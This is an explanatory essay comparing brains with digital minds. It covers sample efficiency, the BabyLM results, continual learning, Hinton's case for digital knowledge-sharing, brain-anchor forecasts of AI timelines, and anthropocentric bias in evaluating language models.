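For vision alone, the gap in how much data brains and machines need may be small. *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023) compared newborn chicks with neural networks that learned from the same surroundings, a chamber containing a single object. The networks learned to represent the object well enough that the paper found no sign they needed more data than the chicks. The comparison matched the surroundings but not the number of images, because researchers have no agreed way to count the images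 an animal sees.

### Evolution as prior training

A teenager can learn to drive in a few dozen hours, while self-driving systems train on billions of miles. The LessWrong post calls comparisons like this unfair because a new network starts with random weights, while the teenager has a brain that evolution prepared for the job and has already spent many years learning how objects and people move.

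Byrnes accepts the point about life experience but thinks a gap would remain. He argues that nobody can produce a competent driver by giving a general learning program the equivalent of 18 years of virtual worlds, videos and books, followed by 30 hours of driving. The post's author sees a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing system could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. Neither claim has been tested, so both rest on judgement.

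How much evolution could have taught the brain in advance depends partly on the size of the genome. Zheng and Meister calculate an upper limit by supposing that every base in human DNA controls some separate feature of the brain. A base can be one of four chemicals, which is two bits:

3 × 10^9 bases × 2 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 0.75 gigabytes

A model with a trillion 16-bit weights takes up 2,000 gigabytes. The genome therefore has no room for a list of synaptic strengths or much knowledge of the world. It cannot contain any English, because the language is far too recent.

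But a good learning method may take little space to encode. The human retina has many millions of neurons but only about 100 types, and changing one gene can alter the wiring in the same way at thousands of places. The program that trains a language model is tiny compared with the model. Evolution could have supplied an efficient learning method and some useful starting assumptions, such as that the world contains solid objects and other agents with goals. In one experiment mentioned in the discussion of the post, programmers built such assumptions into a system, and it learned Atari-style games nearly as efficiently as people do. Byrnes objected that the result is weak evidence about what neural networks can do, because the system did not use deep learning.

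Many linguists believe that children's starting assumptions include some of the structure of language. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) supports this view by noting that children become fluent at a young age, even though they encounter at most about ten million tokens a year and most know fewer than 1,000 words at around three.

Evolution may well explain much of the brain's sample efficiency, but the brain still has that advantage. A digital mind without the assumptions that evolution built into the brain has to get the equivalent from data or from its designers. This looks less hopeless because whatever evolution supplied fits into the genome, which is less than a gigabyte.

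### Models that train on child-sized text

The BabyLM Challenge tests how far engineers can close the gap. Since 2023, entrants have trained language models on no more than 100 million words, roughly as many as a 13-year-old has encountered, or 10 million in a harder category. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports on 32 models. The text included children's stories, film subtitles and speech addressed to children, and a model could go through it about ten times.

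Some of the models trained on 100 million words did about as well on BLiMP as a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama, which had trained on trillions. On GLUE, a set of tasks that test understanding, they scored below both Llama and people. Progress in the 100-million-word category had stalled. The best new entry averaged 58.4 on the language tasks, while the previous year's winning design, GPT-BERT, scored up to 63.0. In the 10-million-word category, the best new entry scored 58.3, one point above the best version of GPT-BERT.

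Adding images to the training data did not improve scores on the language tasks. The only new entry trained on both images and text scored 49.0, below the organisers' own image-and-text models, which scored below the best text-only models. The image data that the organisers supplied may have limited what the models learned, which could partly explain these results.

The BabyLM organisers wanted to replace some tests that require extra training with tests that require only a prompt, but the models had seen too little text to learn reliably from examples in a prompt. Earlier research found that the circuits for this develop only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Children with a small fraction of that experience pick up new games from a brief explanation. So a network with no built-in grammar can learn much of English grammar from about as much language as a child encounters, which weakens the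 linguists' argument, but it does not gain a child's ability to learn new things quickly. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, added a category for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese.

### Learning on the job

People also keep learning while they work. An accountant who discovers on Monday that a client always pays late still knows it on Friday. A deployed model's weights normally stay fixed, so whatever it works out in one session is lost unless software saves it as text and supplies it later. Continual learning is learning that accumulates in the learner over time without erasing what was learned before.

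Learning new things without losing old ones is hard for neural networks because they store everything in the same weights. If a developer trains a model only on a new client's files, gradient descent changes whichever weights reduce the error on those files, including some that the model uses for French verbs, and nothing in the files reveals the damage. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Mixing old examples with the new ones prevents much of it, but doing so after every conversation would be slow and expensive. Separate weights for each user would also make batching less efficient, because a chip could no longer fetch a parameter once and use it for everyone's answer.

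The clearest progress in 2026 was in learning within a session. The best models came to do well on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover. Notes can carry some of this learning into later sessions. A model can write down that a client pays late, but how to spot a suspicious invoice is much harder to write down.

A model's weights still rarely change in a lasting way while it is in use. Byrnes lists continual learning as one way brains differ from even an enormous language model. Another commenter on the LessWrong post thinks the ingredients of more human-like learning already exist, but points out that language models do not use them in practice and that there is no clear roadmap for when the leading ones will.

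### Mortal and immortal computation

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, believes digital minds have an advantage that outweighs all this. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023), he distinguishes two ways to build a machine that learns. One uses low-power analogue parts, no two of which behave exactly alike, and a learning method that makes use of each part's quirks. The weights it learns work only in that device, so what it has learned is lost when the device fails. Hinton calls this mortal computation, and the brain works this way. Laydevant, Wright and colleagues take a similar view of the brain in *The hardware is the software* (2023).

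Digital computation requires more energy and very precise manufacturing, but the same weights produce the same behaviour on any suitable chip, so a digital mind can survive the destruction of its hardware if somebody has stored its weights. *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) describes the same trade-off in hardware design, where chips that exploit their own physics could be much more efficient, but each network would be tied to one chip.

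Hinton's main point is that copies of a model can share what they learn. Suppose two copies train on different documents. One calculates that a certain weight should rise by 0.03, and the other that it should fall by 0.01. Both raise it by the average, 0.01, and change every other weight by its own average. The copies are still identical, and each has learned from both documents. Thousands of copies can pool their updates this way, and developers already use the method to train large models.

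Brains cannot share knowledge by copying connection strengths because a synapse in one person has no exact counterpart in another. One analogue learner can teach another only by getting it to imitate the teacher's outputs, and Hinton calls education "a slow and painful process". He said in a 2025 lecture that digital minds are millions of times more efficient than people at sharing information, according to the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*.

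Copies of a model can pool what they learn only if they start out the same and combine their updates often, because a weight may come to play different roles in copies that train separately for too long. For now, Hinton's advantage applies mainly to training, because the copies that serve the public mostly have fixed weights. They have no updates to pool until the developer trains a new version, perhaps on records of their work.

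### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister's work suggests how slow the human alternative is. They measure how much information a person's behaviour conveys, counting only differences that matter to the task. An expert typist writes 120 words a minute, or two a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit:

2 words per second × 5 characters × 1 bit = 10 bits per second

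A blindfolded Rubik's cube champion takes in the starting position at about 12 bits per second, and a champion at memorising binary digits takes in 5. Some other estimates are higher, such as 39 for speech and 30 to 50 for recognising objects, so "10 bits per second" is a rough average. The eye's light-sensitive cells can transmit more than a billion bits per second.

Other researchers dispute what the figure means. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objected that including the unconscious control of movement would make it much higher, as Zimmer (2024) reported in The New York Times. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, explains that the figure includes the choices of a typist or a Rubik's cube solver but not the fine muscle control needed to carry them out. Jiang adds that a short message can convey a great deal if the speaker and listener already share a language, a history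 and a situation. These are good reasons not to treat 10 bits per second as the speed of the whole brain. The objections matter less for sharing knowledge, because people can share only what they can express.

A model with a trillion 16-bit weights contains 1.6 × 10^13 bits. Sending them at 10 bits per second would take about 50,000 years.

| Channel | Bits per second | Time to send a trillion 16-bit weights |
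|---|---|---|
| Typing | 10 | 51,000 years |
| Speech, at the higher estimate | 39 | 13,000 years |
| Home internet connection | 10^8 | 44 hours |
| Fast link in a data centre | 10^11 | 2 minutes 40 seconds |

The practical difference is smaller than the one in the table, because nobody teaches by dictating synaptic strengths. At 10 bits per second, a textbook of 100,000 words takes 14 hours to read, and it may change how a student thinks about a whole subject. But the student must already know a lot to understand it, and usually needs months of practice afterwards. Every new accountant, for example, has to repeat that training, while a copied model has the skill as soon as the file is transferred.

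### Speed and the number of copies

Digital minds can also work faster than people. If a model writes 100 tokens a second, at two tokens per word, it produces 250 bits per second by Zheng and Meister's measure, as much as 25 expert typists. Zheng and Meister note that when programs play people at the video game StarCraft, organisers have to limit the programs to a human rate of actions. People also pursue only one train of thought at a time. Michael Meister told Scientific American that the reason is "a deep mystery that almost nothing is known about".

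The hardware that trains a model can run a very large number of copies of it. Suppose a developer trains a model on 10^13 tokens in 100 days, which is about 1.2 million tokens a second. Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as running the model on it, so the same machines could in principle run the model on about 3.5 million tokens a second. That is enough for about 350,000 copies working at ten tokens a second each. The real number would be lower, because writing text uses the chips less efficiently than training does.

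Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, expects there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s. Shiller uses the term more narrowly, for AI systems with traits such as stable goals and a consistent personality, and thinks demand is more likely than computing power to limit their number. They are hard to count because one model running on one group of chips might provide a hundred people with separate virtual friends.

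A hundred thousand copies are less useful than a hundred thousand different experts, because copies tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a reviewer overlooks 10% of the errors in a set of accounts, and a firm relies on the majority verdict of three reviewers. If their oversights are independent, the majority misses

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

or 2.8% of the errors. If the reviewers are copies that overlook the same things, it still misses 10%. In practice copies differ a little, because software chooses their words partly at random and they may have different notes, so comparing several attempts removes some mistakes. It cannot remove one that the weights produce every time. People's slow and imperfect way of sharing knowledge at least leaves them with different blind spots. On the other hand, once a developer corrects a fault in the weights, the correction can reach every copy at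 once.

### Whether the advantages offset each other

Machines learn less from each example than people do, but for knowledge that exists as text, their speed more than makes up for it. Le calculates that a person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to get through 10^13 tokens, which a cluster of chips can process in months. The same is true of games, where a program can generate its own experience. DeepMind's AlphaStar needed 13,300 years of play against versions of itself to reach the top level at StarCraft, but it finished within weeks because many copies played at once.

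Extra speed helps little when there is no more data to learn from. A family firm, for example, has one set of books and a few unwritten habits. A new accountant can learn them in a few weeks, but a thousand copies of a model would still have only that one set of books to learn from. Doctors who treat a very rare disease face much the same problem, as does anyone responding to something that has just happened for the first time.

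Much work falls between these extremes. If 10,000 firms use copies of the same model for accounting and let the developer train the next version on the results, that version can learn from more firms than any accountant sees in a career. It would probably be better at problems that many of those firms share. It would still need help with details specific to one firm, such as a customer who pays in cash every December and never asks for a receipt.

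## Forecasting machine abilities from the brain

Since at least the 1980s, forecasters have used the brain to estimate when machines will match people. They work out how much of some resource the brain uses, treat that as a guide to how much AI will need, and calculate when engineers will have that much. Such an estimate is called a brain anchor, or biological anchor.

### Matching the brain's speed

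The simplest way to forecast machine abilities from the brain is to compare computing speeds. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), an imagined dialogue with past forecasters, begins with Hans Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*. Moravec scaled up his estimate for the retina and put the whole brain at 10^13 operations per second. Supercomputer speed had followed a regular curve for decades, and he calculated that it would reach 10^13 by about 2010. He expected machines with human-level intelligence at around the same time. If computers double in speed every year, a tenfold error in the brain estimate would move that date by only a little more than three years.

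Japan's Earth Simulator passed 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s in 2002, earlier than forecast, but no one had a program that could turn such speed into general intelligence, either then or in 2010.

Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, cites Ray Kurzweil's 1999 forecast as perhaps the most famous example of this kind of reasoning. Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 10^16 operations per second and used Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, to predict human-level AI in 2029. In 2001 he doubled his estimate for the brain and expected a $1,000 computer to match it in 2023. The best consumer graphics card of that year cost about $1,600 and performed about 7 × 10^14 FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers, roughly a thirtieth of his forecast. Yet his date for human-level AI looks far more plausible now than in 1999. The hardware Moravec forecast arrived early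 without the intelligence he expected, while Kurzweil's cheap hardware is late even though AI may be roughly on schedule. The date when computers match the brain's speed therefore does not seem to determine when human-level AI arrives.

### Matching the cost of training

In a 2020 draft report, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, based a forecast on the cost of training a mind instead of the speed needed to run one. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* summarises the report. Cotra asked when a developer could first afford to train a "transformative" model, one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how much computation this would take with 2020 methods, then allowed for later improvements in those methods.

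It is hard to say what counts as training a brain. It could be a person's childhood or the whole of evolution. Cotra used six anchors and weighted each by how plausible she found it.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | Brain-like computing speed, feedback within 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
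| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium-horizon network | Brain-like computing speed, feedback within 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long-horizon network | Brain-like computing speed, feedback within 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | Computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is far too low.

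A brain that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for 32 years, or a billion seconds, performs 10^24 FLOP. Cotra's median for the lifetime anchor is 10,000 times higher, partly because the things engineers build are often less efficient than their natural counterparts. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that 10^21 of our ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one had the nervous system of a nematode worm.

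The three network anchors use scaling laws to estimate how much data a network with the brain's computing speed would need. They differ in the "effective horizon", which is roughly how much data it takes to tell whether a change to the model was an improvement. A next-word prediction can be checked at once, but it may take years to tell whether a decision about running a company was good, so training a model to run one requires far more computation for each lesson. Cotra considered the horizon the largest uncertainty in the report.

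Cotra then projected how much computation developers could afford. She expected better algorithms to halve the computation needed every two to three years, and the price of computation to halve every two and a half. She expected spending on a training run to double every two years from 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. This gave a 10% chance of a transformative model by 2031, 50% by 2052 (which she rounded to 2050) and about 78% by 2100.

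Two years later, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) raised her probability of transformative AI by 2030 to 15%, and gave 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her median moved to 2040, as Stein-Perlman (2022) noted in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*. She had lowered the bar for "transformative", come to think that short-horizon training might be enough, and seen AI improve surprisingly fast.

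### Why the date was too late

By 2026 most forecasts were earlier still. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) traces the error using John Crox's 2025 report card on Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of the model. Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and hardware prices, but they expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and the actual gain was about 200%. Effective computation, the computation a developer uses multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, grew 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold they had expected.

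Such a gap adds up quickly. GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, and the medium-horizon anchor is 3 × 10^11 times as much. At a constant rate of growth, covering that distance takes

ln(3 × 10^11) ÷ ln 3.6 ≈ 21 years

ln(3 × 10^11) ÷ ln 10.7 ≈ 11 years

The same anchor therefore gives 2041 at one rate and 2031 at the other. Cotra's own median was later than both because she expected growth to slow. Davidson's version gave 2030 when Crox put in the measured rates.

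Cotra based her estimate of how fast algorithms improve mainly on one study of image classifiers, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 network halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate because she suspected that progress on one well-defined test would exaggerate progress toward a transformative model. She wrote that she spent less time on this part of her forecasting model than on any other. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching a 2012 network had become easy.

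The biology affected the forecast less than one would guess from the report's title. According to Astral Codex Ten, the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and a model that keeps only the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days gives almost the same dates as the full model. With the right growth rates, Cotra's anchors would have produced a remarkable forecast in 2020, though it is hard to tell how much of that would have been luck.

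### Extrapolating from current machines

The usual alternative is to forecast from what AI can do now and how fast it is improving. Erdil accepts that this works well for tasks machines already do passably, but argues that it fails for tasks they cannot yet do at all, and blames it for a series of bad forecasts.

In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts how far their field had come toward human-level abilities in the previous 20 years. Extrapolating from their answers put those abilities a century or more away. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne wrote that what computers can do depends on a programmer's ability to write rules for every contingency. Deep learning, in which nobody writes those rules, was already starting to prove them wrong. Economists then began to call AI systems "prediction machines", because the successful systems of the 2010s sorted and predicted things.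 Soon afterwards, models began to write and draw. The computer scientist Andrew Ng published a table of AI's abilities in 2016 that did not include question answering, image generation, programming or mathematics.

Erdil's most recent example is a 2024 paper by the economist Daron Acemoglu, which estimates that AI will raise American output by about 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu took an estimate that language models could affect 20% of tasks, measured by wages, and another that automation would pay for itself in 23% of such cases. He assumed that it would cut the cost of those tasks by about 15%. In Erdil's reconstruction:

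0.20 × 0.23 × (1/0.85 − 1) ≈ 0.8%

Erdil considers this reasonable for a technology that amounts to better language models, but expects AI to take on many tasks outside the 20%. The ten years Acemoglu's forecast covers are not over, so it has not failed as the older examples did.

These cases show that people tend to imagine future AI as a better version of the present kind. They do not show that reasoning from the brain works better, since Moravec reasoned that way and expected human-level machines by 2010. Cotra's model also relied partly on extrapolating trends in spending and hardware prices, and those trends held up well.

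### The brain as an existence proof

Erdil uses the brain differently from Moravec. Whatever a brain can do is possible with the brain's resources, so for any such task, Erdil argues, the following should be enough to build a neural network that does it:

- 10^15 FLOP/s to run the network, a common estimate of the brain's own speed
- 10^24 FLOP to train it, the total for a brain's first 30 years or so at that speed
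- a learning algorithm much smaller than 100 megabytes, which an evolutionary search could find with much less than 10^45 FLOP
- as much training data as a person takes in over a lifetime

The size of the genome limits how large the algorithm can be, and thermodynamics limits how much useful computation evolution could have done to find it. In March 2025 Erdil judged that developers already had the hardware, training computation and data for most tasks, but lacked the algorithm.

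To estimate when they might find it, Erdil assumes that the computation they need is equally likely to fall within any factor of ten between what the field had already spent and 10^45 FLOP. The field had probably spent between 10^26 and 10^30, which leaves 15 to 19 factors of ten. Erdil expected the total to grow a thousandfold by the end of the decade, or by three factors of ten:

3 ÷ 19 ≈ 16%

3 ÷ 15 = 20%

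Erdil takes the higher figure and halves it in case the whole model is wrong, which gives a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. Erdil thinks the true chance should be higher because developers, unlike evolution, can make up for a worse algorithm with more training and can spread the cost of training over every copy of the model.

Spreading the probability evenly is the weakest step, because it treats research as a search in which nobody learns how close the answer is. The arithmetic cannot show whether current methods need only refinement, which would put most of the probability in the next few factors of ten, or lack something fundamental, which would put it much further out.

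The brain is also a weaker existence proof for digital machines than it seems. It shows that a physical system can do these tasks on 20 watts, but the claim that a digital computer could do them with 10^15 FLOP/s is an estimate, which Carlsmith thought only more likely than not to be correct. And because people partly choose what they see and hear, a recording of everything one person saw and heard might teach a machine less than the person learned by living through it.

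### Whether one design's needs predict another's

Yudkowsky thinks all forecasts of this type fail for the same reason. The date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind requires given that knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the first of these. The brain provides a figure for the third, but only for minds built the way evolution built them, and engineers won't build them that way.

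Yudkowsky's best-known illustration compares computation to power. The brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody infers that human-level AI should arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because chips and neurons obviously use energy in very different ways. He argues that they use computation just as differently, and that comparing FLOP seems more sensible than comparing watts only because people know so little about how either kind of mind works.

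Comparing brains and machines by computation is slightly less flawed than comparing them by power consumption. Networks reliably improve when developers train them with more computation, whereas running the same calculation on a less efficient chip uses more power without improving the model. Computation therefore limits what AI can do in a way that electrical power by itself does not. This does not show that a network needs the same amount of computation as a brain, so Yudkowsky's objection stands on that point.

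Yudkowsky goes further and argues that the anchors are predictably too high. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do in parallel what a chip can do in sequence. A fast sequential machine can imitate a slow parallel one with the same number of operations, but the reverse is often impossible because many steps need the result of an earlier one. Researchers also keep learning, which reduces the computation needed to build AI. Around 2006, someone online added up the computation in all the brains that led to ours, got about 10^43 operations, and concluded that AI was a long way off. Yudkowsky dismissed the figure because it was the computation needed to build a mind with no idea how to design one.

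If that is right, an anchor could still be useful as a limit, though not as the middle of the range. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of Open Philanthropy, defends Cotra's report this way in Cold Takes' *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. But even the limit could be too low if it counts only neurons. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* points out that evolution had a whole planet to test its designs on, and a computer would have to simulate that environment as well as the brains.

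Yudkowsky also doubted that one number could capture progress in algorithms. By his reckoning, Cotra's rate implied that AI methods had become about 50 times as efficient between 2006 and 2021. The methods of 2006 could then have matched the systems of 2021 if given 50 times their computing power, which he found absurd. Davidson (2026) supports part of this in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explaining that many improvements help little in small training runs but a lot in large ones, so the gain from better algorithms depends on the size of the run.

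The outcome so far is mixed. Astral Codex Ten finds no breakthrough since 2020 large enough to break the trend Cotra relied on, though in 2024 developers started to get better answers by letting models compute for longer before they reply. Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was too late. He also joked that forecasters always put human-level AI 30 years away, which fits both Kurzweil's forecast and Cotra's.

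### Birds and planes

Many people argue that matching the brain will take a very long time because it is intricate, efficient and poorly understood. Kokotajlo replies in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* that the brain would have these traits whether AI is hard or easy to build.

Even if a simple network with ten times the brain's size and training could do everything a person can, evolution would not have produced it. A brain that large would use ten times the energy, slow its owner down and be too big for the birth canal. A childhood ten times as long would give a child far more chances to die before reproducing, so evolution favors built-in instincts. Natural selection also acts on millions of individuals over millions of generations, which makes clever refinements very easy to find. And an animal with no instincts might be brilliant but lack the drive to reproduce.

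In terms of probability, the brain's complexity is evidence that AI is hard only if it would be less likely in a world where AI is easy. Suppose someone thinks the two worlds equally likely, and expects a complex brain with certainty if AI is hard and with 90% probability if it is easy. Finding that the brain is complex raises the chance that AI is hard from 50% to

0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 53%

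Kokotajlo compares this with flight. In the 1890s nobody understood how buzzards soar for miles without flapping, or how birds stay stable in gusts. Aeroplanes flew anyway, and they remain much less energy-efficient than birds. Kokotajlo and an assistant collected data on engines and found that the power-to-weight ratio had been rising for decades and reached that of bird muscle around the time of the Wright brothers' first flight in 1903. If network size and length of training matter for AI as the power-to-weight ratio did for flight, human-level systems might follow soon after developers can train a network as large as a brain for as long as a human lifetime.

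The analogy is weakest at that last step. Birds and planes obey the same aerodynamics. In level flight, the power that either needs per kilogram is

power per kilogram = g × speed ÷ (lift ÷ drag)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 13 metres per second, with lift eight times drag, this comes to about 16 watts per kilogram, whether the flyer has feathers or a propeller. Bird muscle was a sensible benchmark for engines because of this shared law. No known law says how much ability a given amount of size and training produces in brains and networks alike. The scaling laws describe networks only, and Kokotajlo leaves the claim that size and training time are the key variables without a defence.

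The history of flight is also less tidy than the graph. Samuel Langley's 1903 aircraft had an engine with about four times as much power for its weight as the Wrights', but it fell into the Potomac River twice, the second time nine days before the Wrights flew. Kokotajlo would answer that insight decided who flew first and engine power decided in which decade, which is consistent with Langley's failure. But flight is a single case, which Kokotajlo calls weak evidence, and other cases have gone differently. Yudkowsky points out that if matching a brain's computing power were nearly enough to match its abilities, the supercomputers of 1988, when Moravec made his forecast, should have come closer to matching the vision and agility of spiders.

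So the analogy works as a rebuttal but not as a forecast. Anyone arguing from a feature of the brain has to show that AI needs that feature and that developers will not soon find a way to provide it. Kokotajlo thought sample efficiency might pass this test. A machine that needs many examples to learn could be fine at call-centre work, where there are millions, but useless at running a company, where conditions change before it has seen enough. He was not convinced, because someone in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly that planes would need a bird's energy efficiency.

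### The anchors and the record

Developers passed the 10^24 FLOP of a human lifetime by 2022, when Google trained its language model PaLM with about 2.5 × 10^24. Erdil's essay implies early 2023, which is slightly too late. PaLM was impressive for its time but far less capable than a person at most kinds of work. A forecast of human-level AI as soon as training reached a lifetime's computation would therefore have been wrong, much as Moravec's was. PaLM doesn't contradict Erdil's claim, which also requires the right algorithm.

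In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to a proposal from OpenAI with a post on possible limits for AI development, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The post includes data on how well Anthropic's models predict text. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov points out that the largest Claude models may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of them.

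The limit of 10^26 FLOP is 100 times the lifetime figure, which is itself very uncertain. Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, from modelling the brain's cells, gives between 10^22 and 10^26 FLOP over a billion seconds. Training some of the world's best models therefore took an amount of computation that a human brain might plausibly perform by the age of 30.

Comparing them with Cotra's anchors takes another step, because her figures assume the algorithms of 2020. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year from 2020 to 2026, then 10^26 FLOP in 2026 achieves as much as

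10^26 × 3^6 ≈ 7 × 10^28 FLOP

would have achieved in 2020. This is seven times Cotra's median for the lifetime anchor and less than a thousandth of her median for the short-horizon network. The models it bought can do a great deal of skilled work, which makes the highest anchors look far too pessimistic as estimates of what useful AI requires. They had not yet changed the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, so the record has not settled how much computation a transformative model needs.

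The closeness to the lifetime figure could be a coincidence, since developers decide how much to spend on training according to their budgets and what customers will pay for. It therefore doesn't prove that the brain was the right guide. Models also acquire their abilities differently from people, since they read thousands of times more words than any person. Even among models, computation is a poor measure of ability. Three versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) predicted text about equally well after the first stage of training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own index of capabilities, largely because of differences in the later stage, where models practise on problems.

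Every brain anchor is a human-centred standard, because it takes a person as the unit of computation or data and "human level" as the goal. Erdil's conditions apply only to tasks that brains can do, so they set no limit on the resources needed for tasks beyond human ability. They can also greatly overestimate the resources needed for tasks that people do badly, such as multiplying eight-digit numbers. Erdil expects AI to match people first where it has plenty of data and where the brain's algorithms are poor, and includes scientific reasoning in that group. This is an application of Moravec's paradox, that much of what people find hard is easy for machines, and the reverse. Kokotajlo adds that a system could transform the world while remaining worse than people at some things, if it were vastly better at others. An anchor for human-level AI would not predict when such a system would arrive.

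## How human-centred assumptions distort tests of machine minds

Forecasts of machines' future abilities usually start from tests of their current ones. Most of those tests come from psychology or education, where an examiner assumes that a candidate can read the question, wants to pass and has not memorised thousands of past papers. Any of these assumptions may be false for a digital mind, which can make its score too low or too high.

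### Two opposite errors

Anthropomorphism means attributing human qualities to a system without enough evidence. Its opposite is anthropocentric bias, which means applying human standards without showing that they apply. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, the philosophers Millière and Rathkopf (2026) suspect that AI researchers often show anthropocentric bias because they are trying to avoid anthropomorphism.

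People who study animals made both mistakes long before chatbots. In 1904 an official German study accepted that a horse called Clever Hans could do arithmetic, because he tapped out correct answers with his hoof. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recounts in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* how the psychologist Oscar Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when he couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans had learned to stop tapping when the questioner's expression changed.

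Researchers made the opposite error with dogs. Experimenters hid a treat in a container, moved the container out of sight, left the treat there and showed the dog that the container was empty. Dogs searched badly, so researchers concluded that they could not keep track of hidden objects. But Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz explain in *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems* that the container distracted the dogs, which followed it instead of the treat. Other tasks suggest that dogs can keep track of hidden objects.

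Animal psychologists have a rule against mistakes like the one about Hans. Morgan's Canon, named after the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan, forbids explaining behaviour by a higher mental process if a lower one can fairly account for it. The philosopher Cameron Buckner (2013), in *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum*, points out that the rule doesn't protect against underrating animals. He is especially concerned about "anthropofabulation", his name for the bias of judging animals by an exaggerated idea of what people do.

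Buckner's main example is theory of mind, the ability to work out what others see, want or believe. Some sceptics say chimpanzees lack it because they do not represent mental states abstractly across very different situations. Yet Daniel Povinelli, a leading sceptic, has conceded that people do not rely on such abstract representation in most everyday dealings with each other. The sceptics have therefore defined "theory of mind" by the best that people can do, and few experiments could show that chimpanzees meet that definition.

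In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Buckner extends the argument to neural networks, arguing that critics examine a network's score closely but seldom ask how the human score came about, or whether people would do as well as the critics assume.

### Performance and competence

Millière and Rathkopf define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence as its capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or know the material but perform badly because they panic.

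The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction to explain why people make mistakes in languages they know. Most English speakers stumble over "The key that the man that the dog bit dropped is rusty", although it follows the same rules as "The key that the man dropped is rusty". They know the rules but run short of working memory.

The psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, shows what psychologists gained from this distinction. In experiments, babies stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface, so they apparently expect unsupported things to fall. They seem to drop their favourite toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they know nothing about gravity.

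Removing an obstacle does not always reveal a hidden ability. Chimpanzees who grow up among people never learn to speak, but that might only be because their vocal tracts are the wrong shape. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky in a human family and taught him American Sign Language. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar, so the difference in language ability between chimpanzees and children seems real.

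Firestone calls tests that allow for each creature's limitations "species-fair". To make comparisons between people and machines fairer, he recommends that researchers put human-like limits on the machine, put machine-like limits on people, or give each a version of the task that suits it. He and Zhenglong Zhou put machine-like limits on people in a study of image classifiers, which have to choose from a fixed list of labels and sometimes label a pattern of visual noise "armadillo". Given such images and a choice of labels, people picked the machine's label more often than chance would predict, so these odd labels don't prove that classifiers process images in a completely different way from people.

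### Extra demands in the task

Researchers who study language models often use the distinction between competence and performance to explain away good scores, but rarely to explain bad ones. Millière and Rathkopf call the assumption that a failed test always shows a lack of competence "auxiliary oversight". This assumption ignores auxiliary factors, which lower a score but are not part of the ability being tested. Millière and Rathkopf describe three kinds that affect language models: extra demands in the task, limits on computation while the model answers, and interference between mechanisms inside the network.

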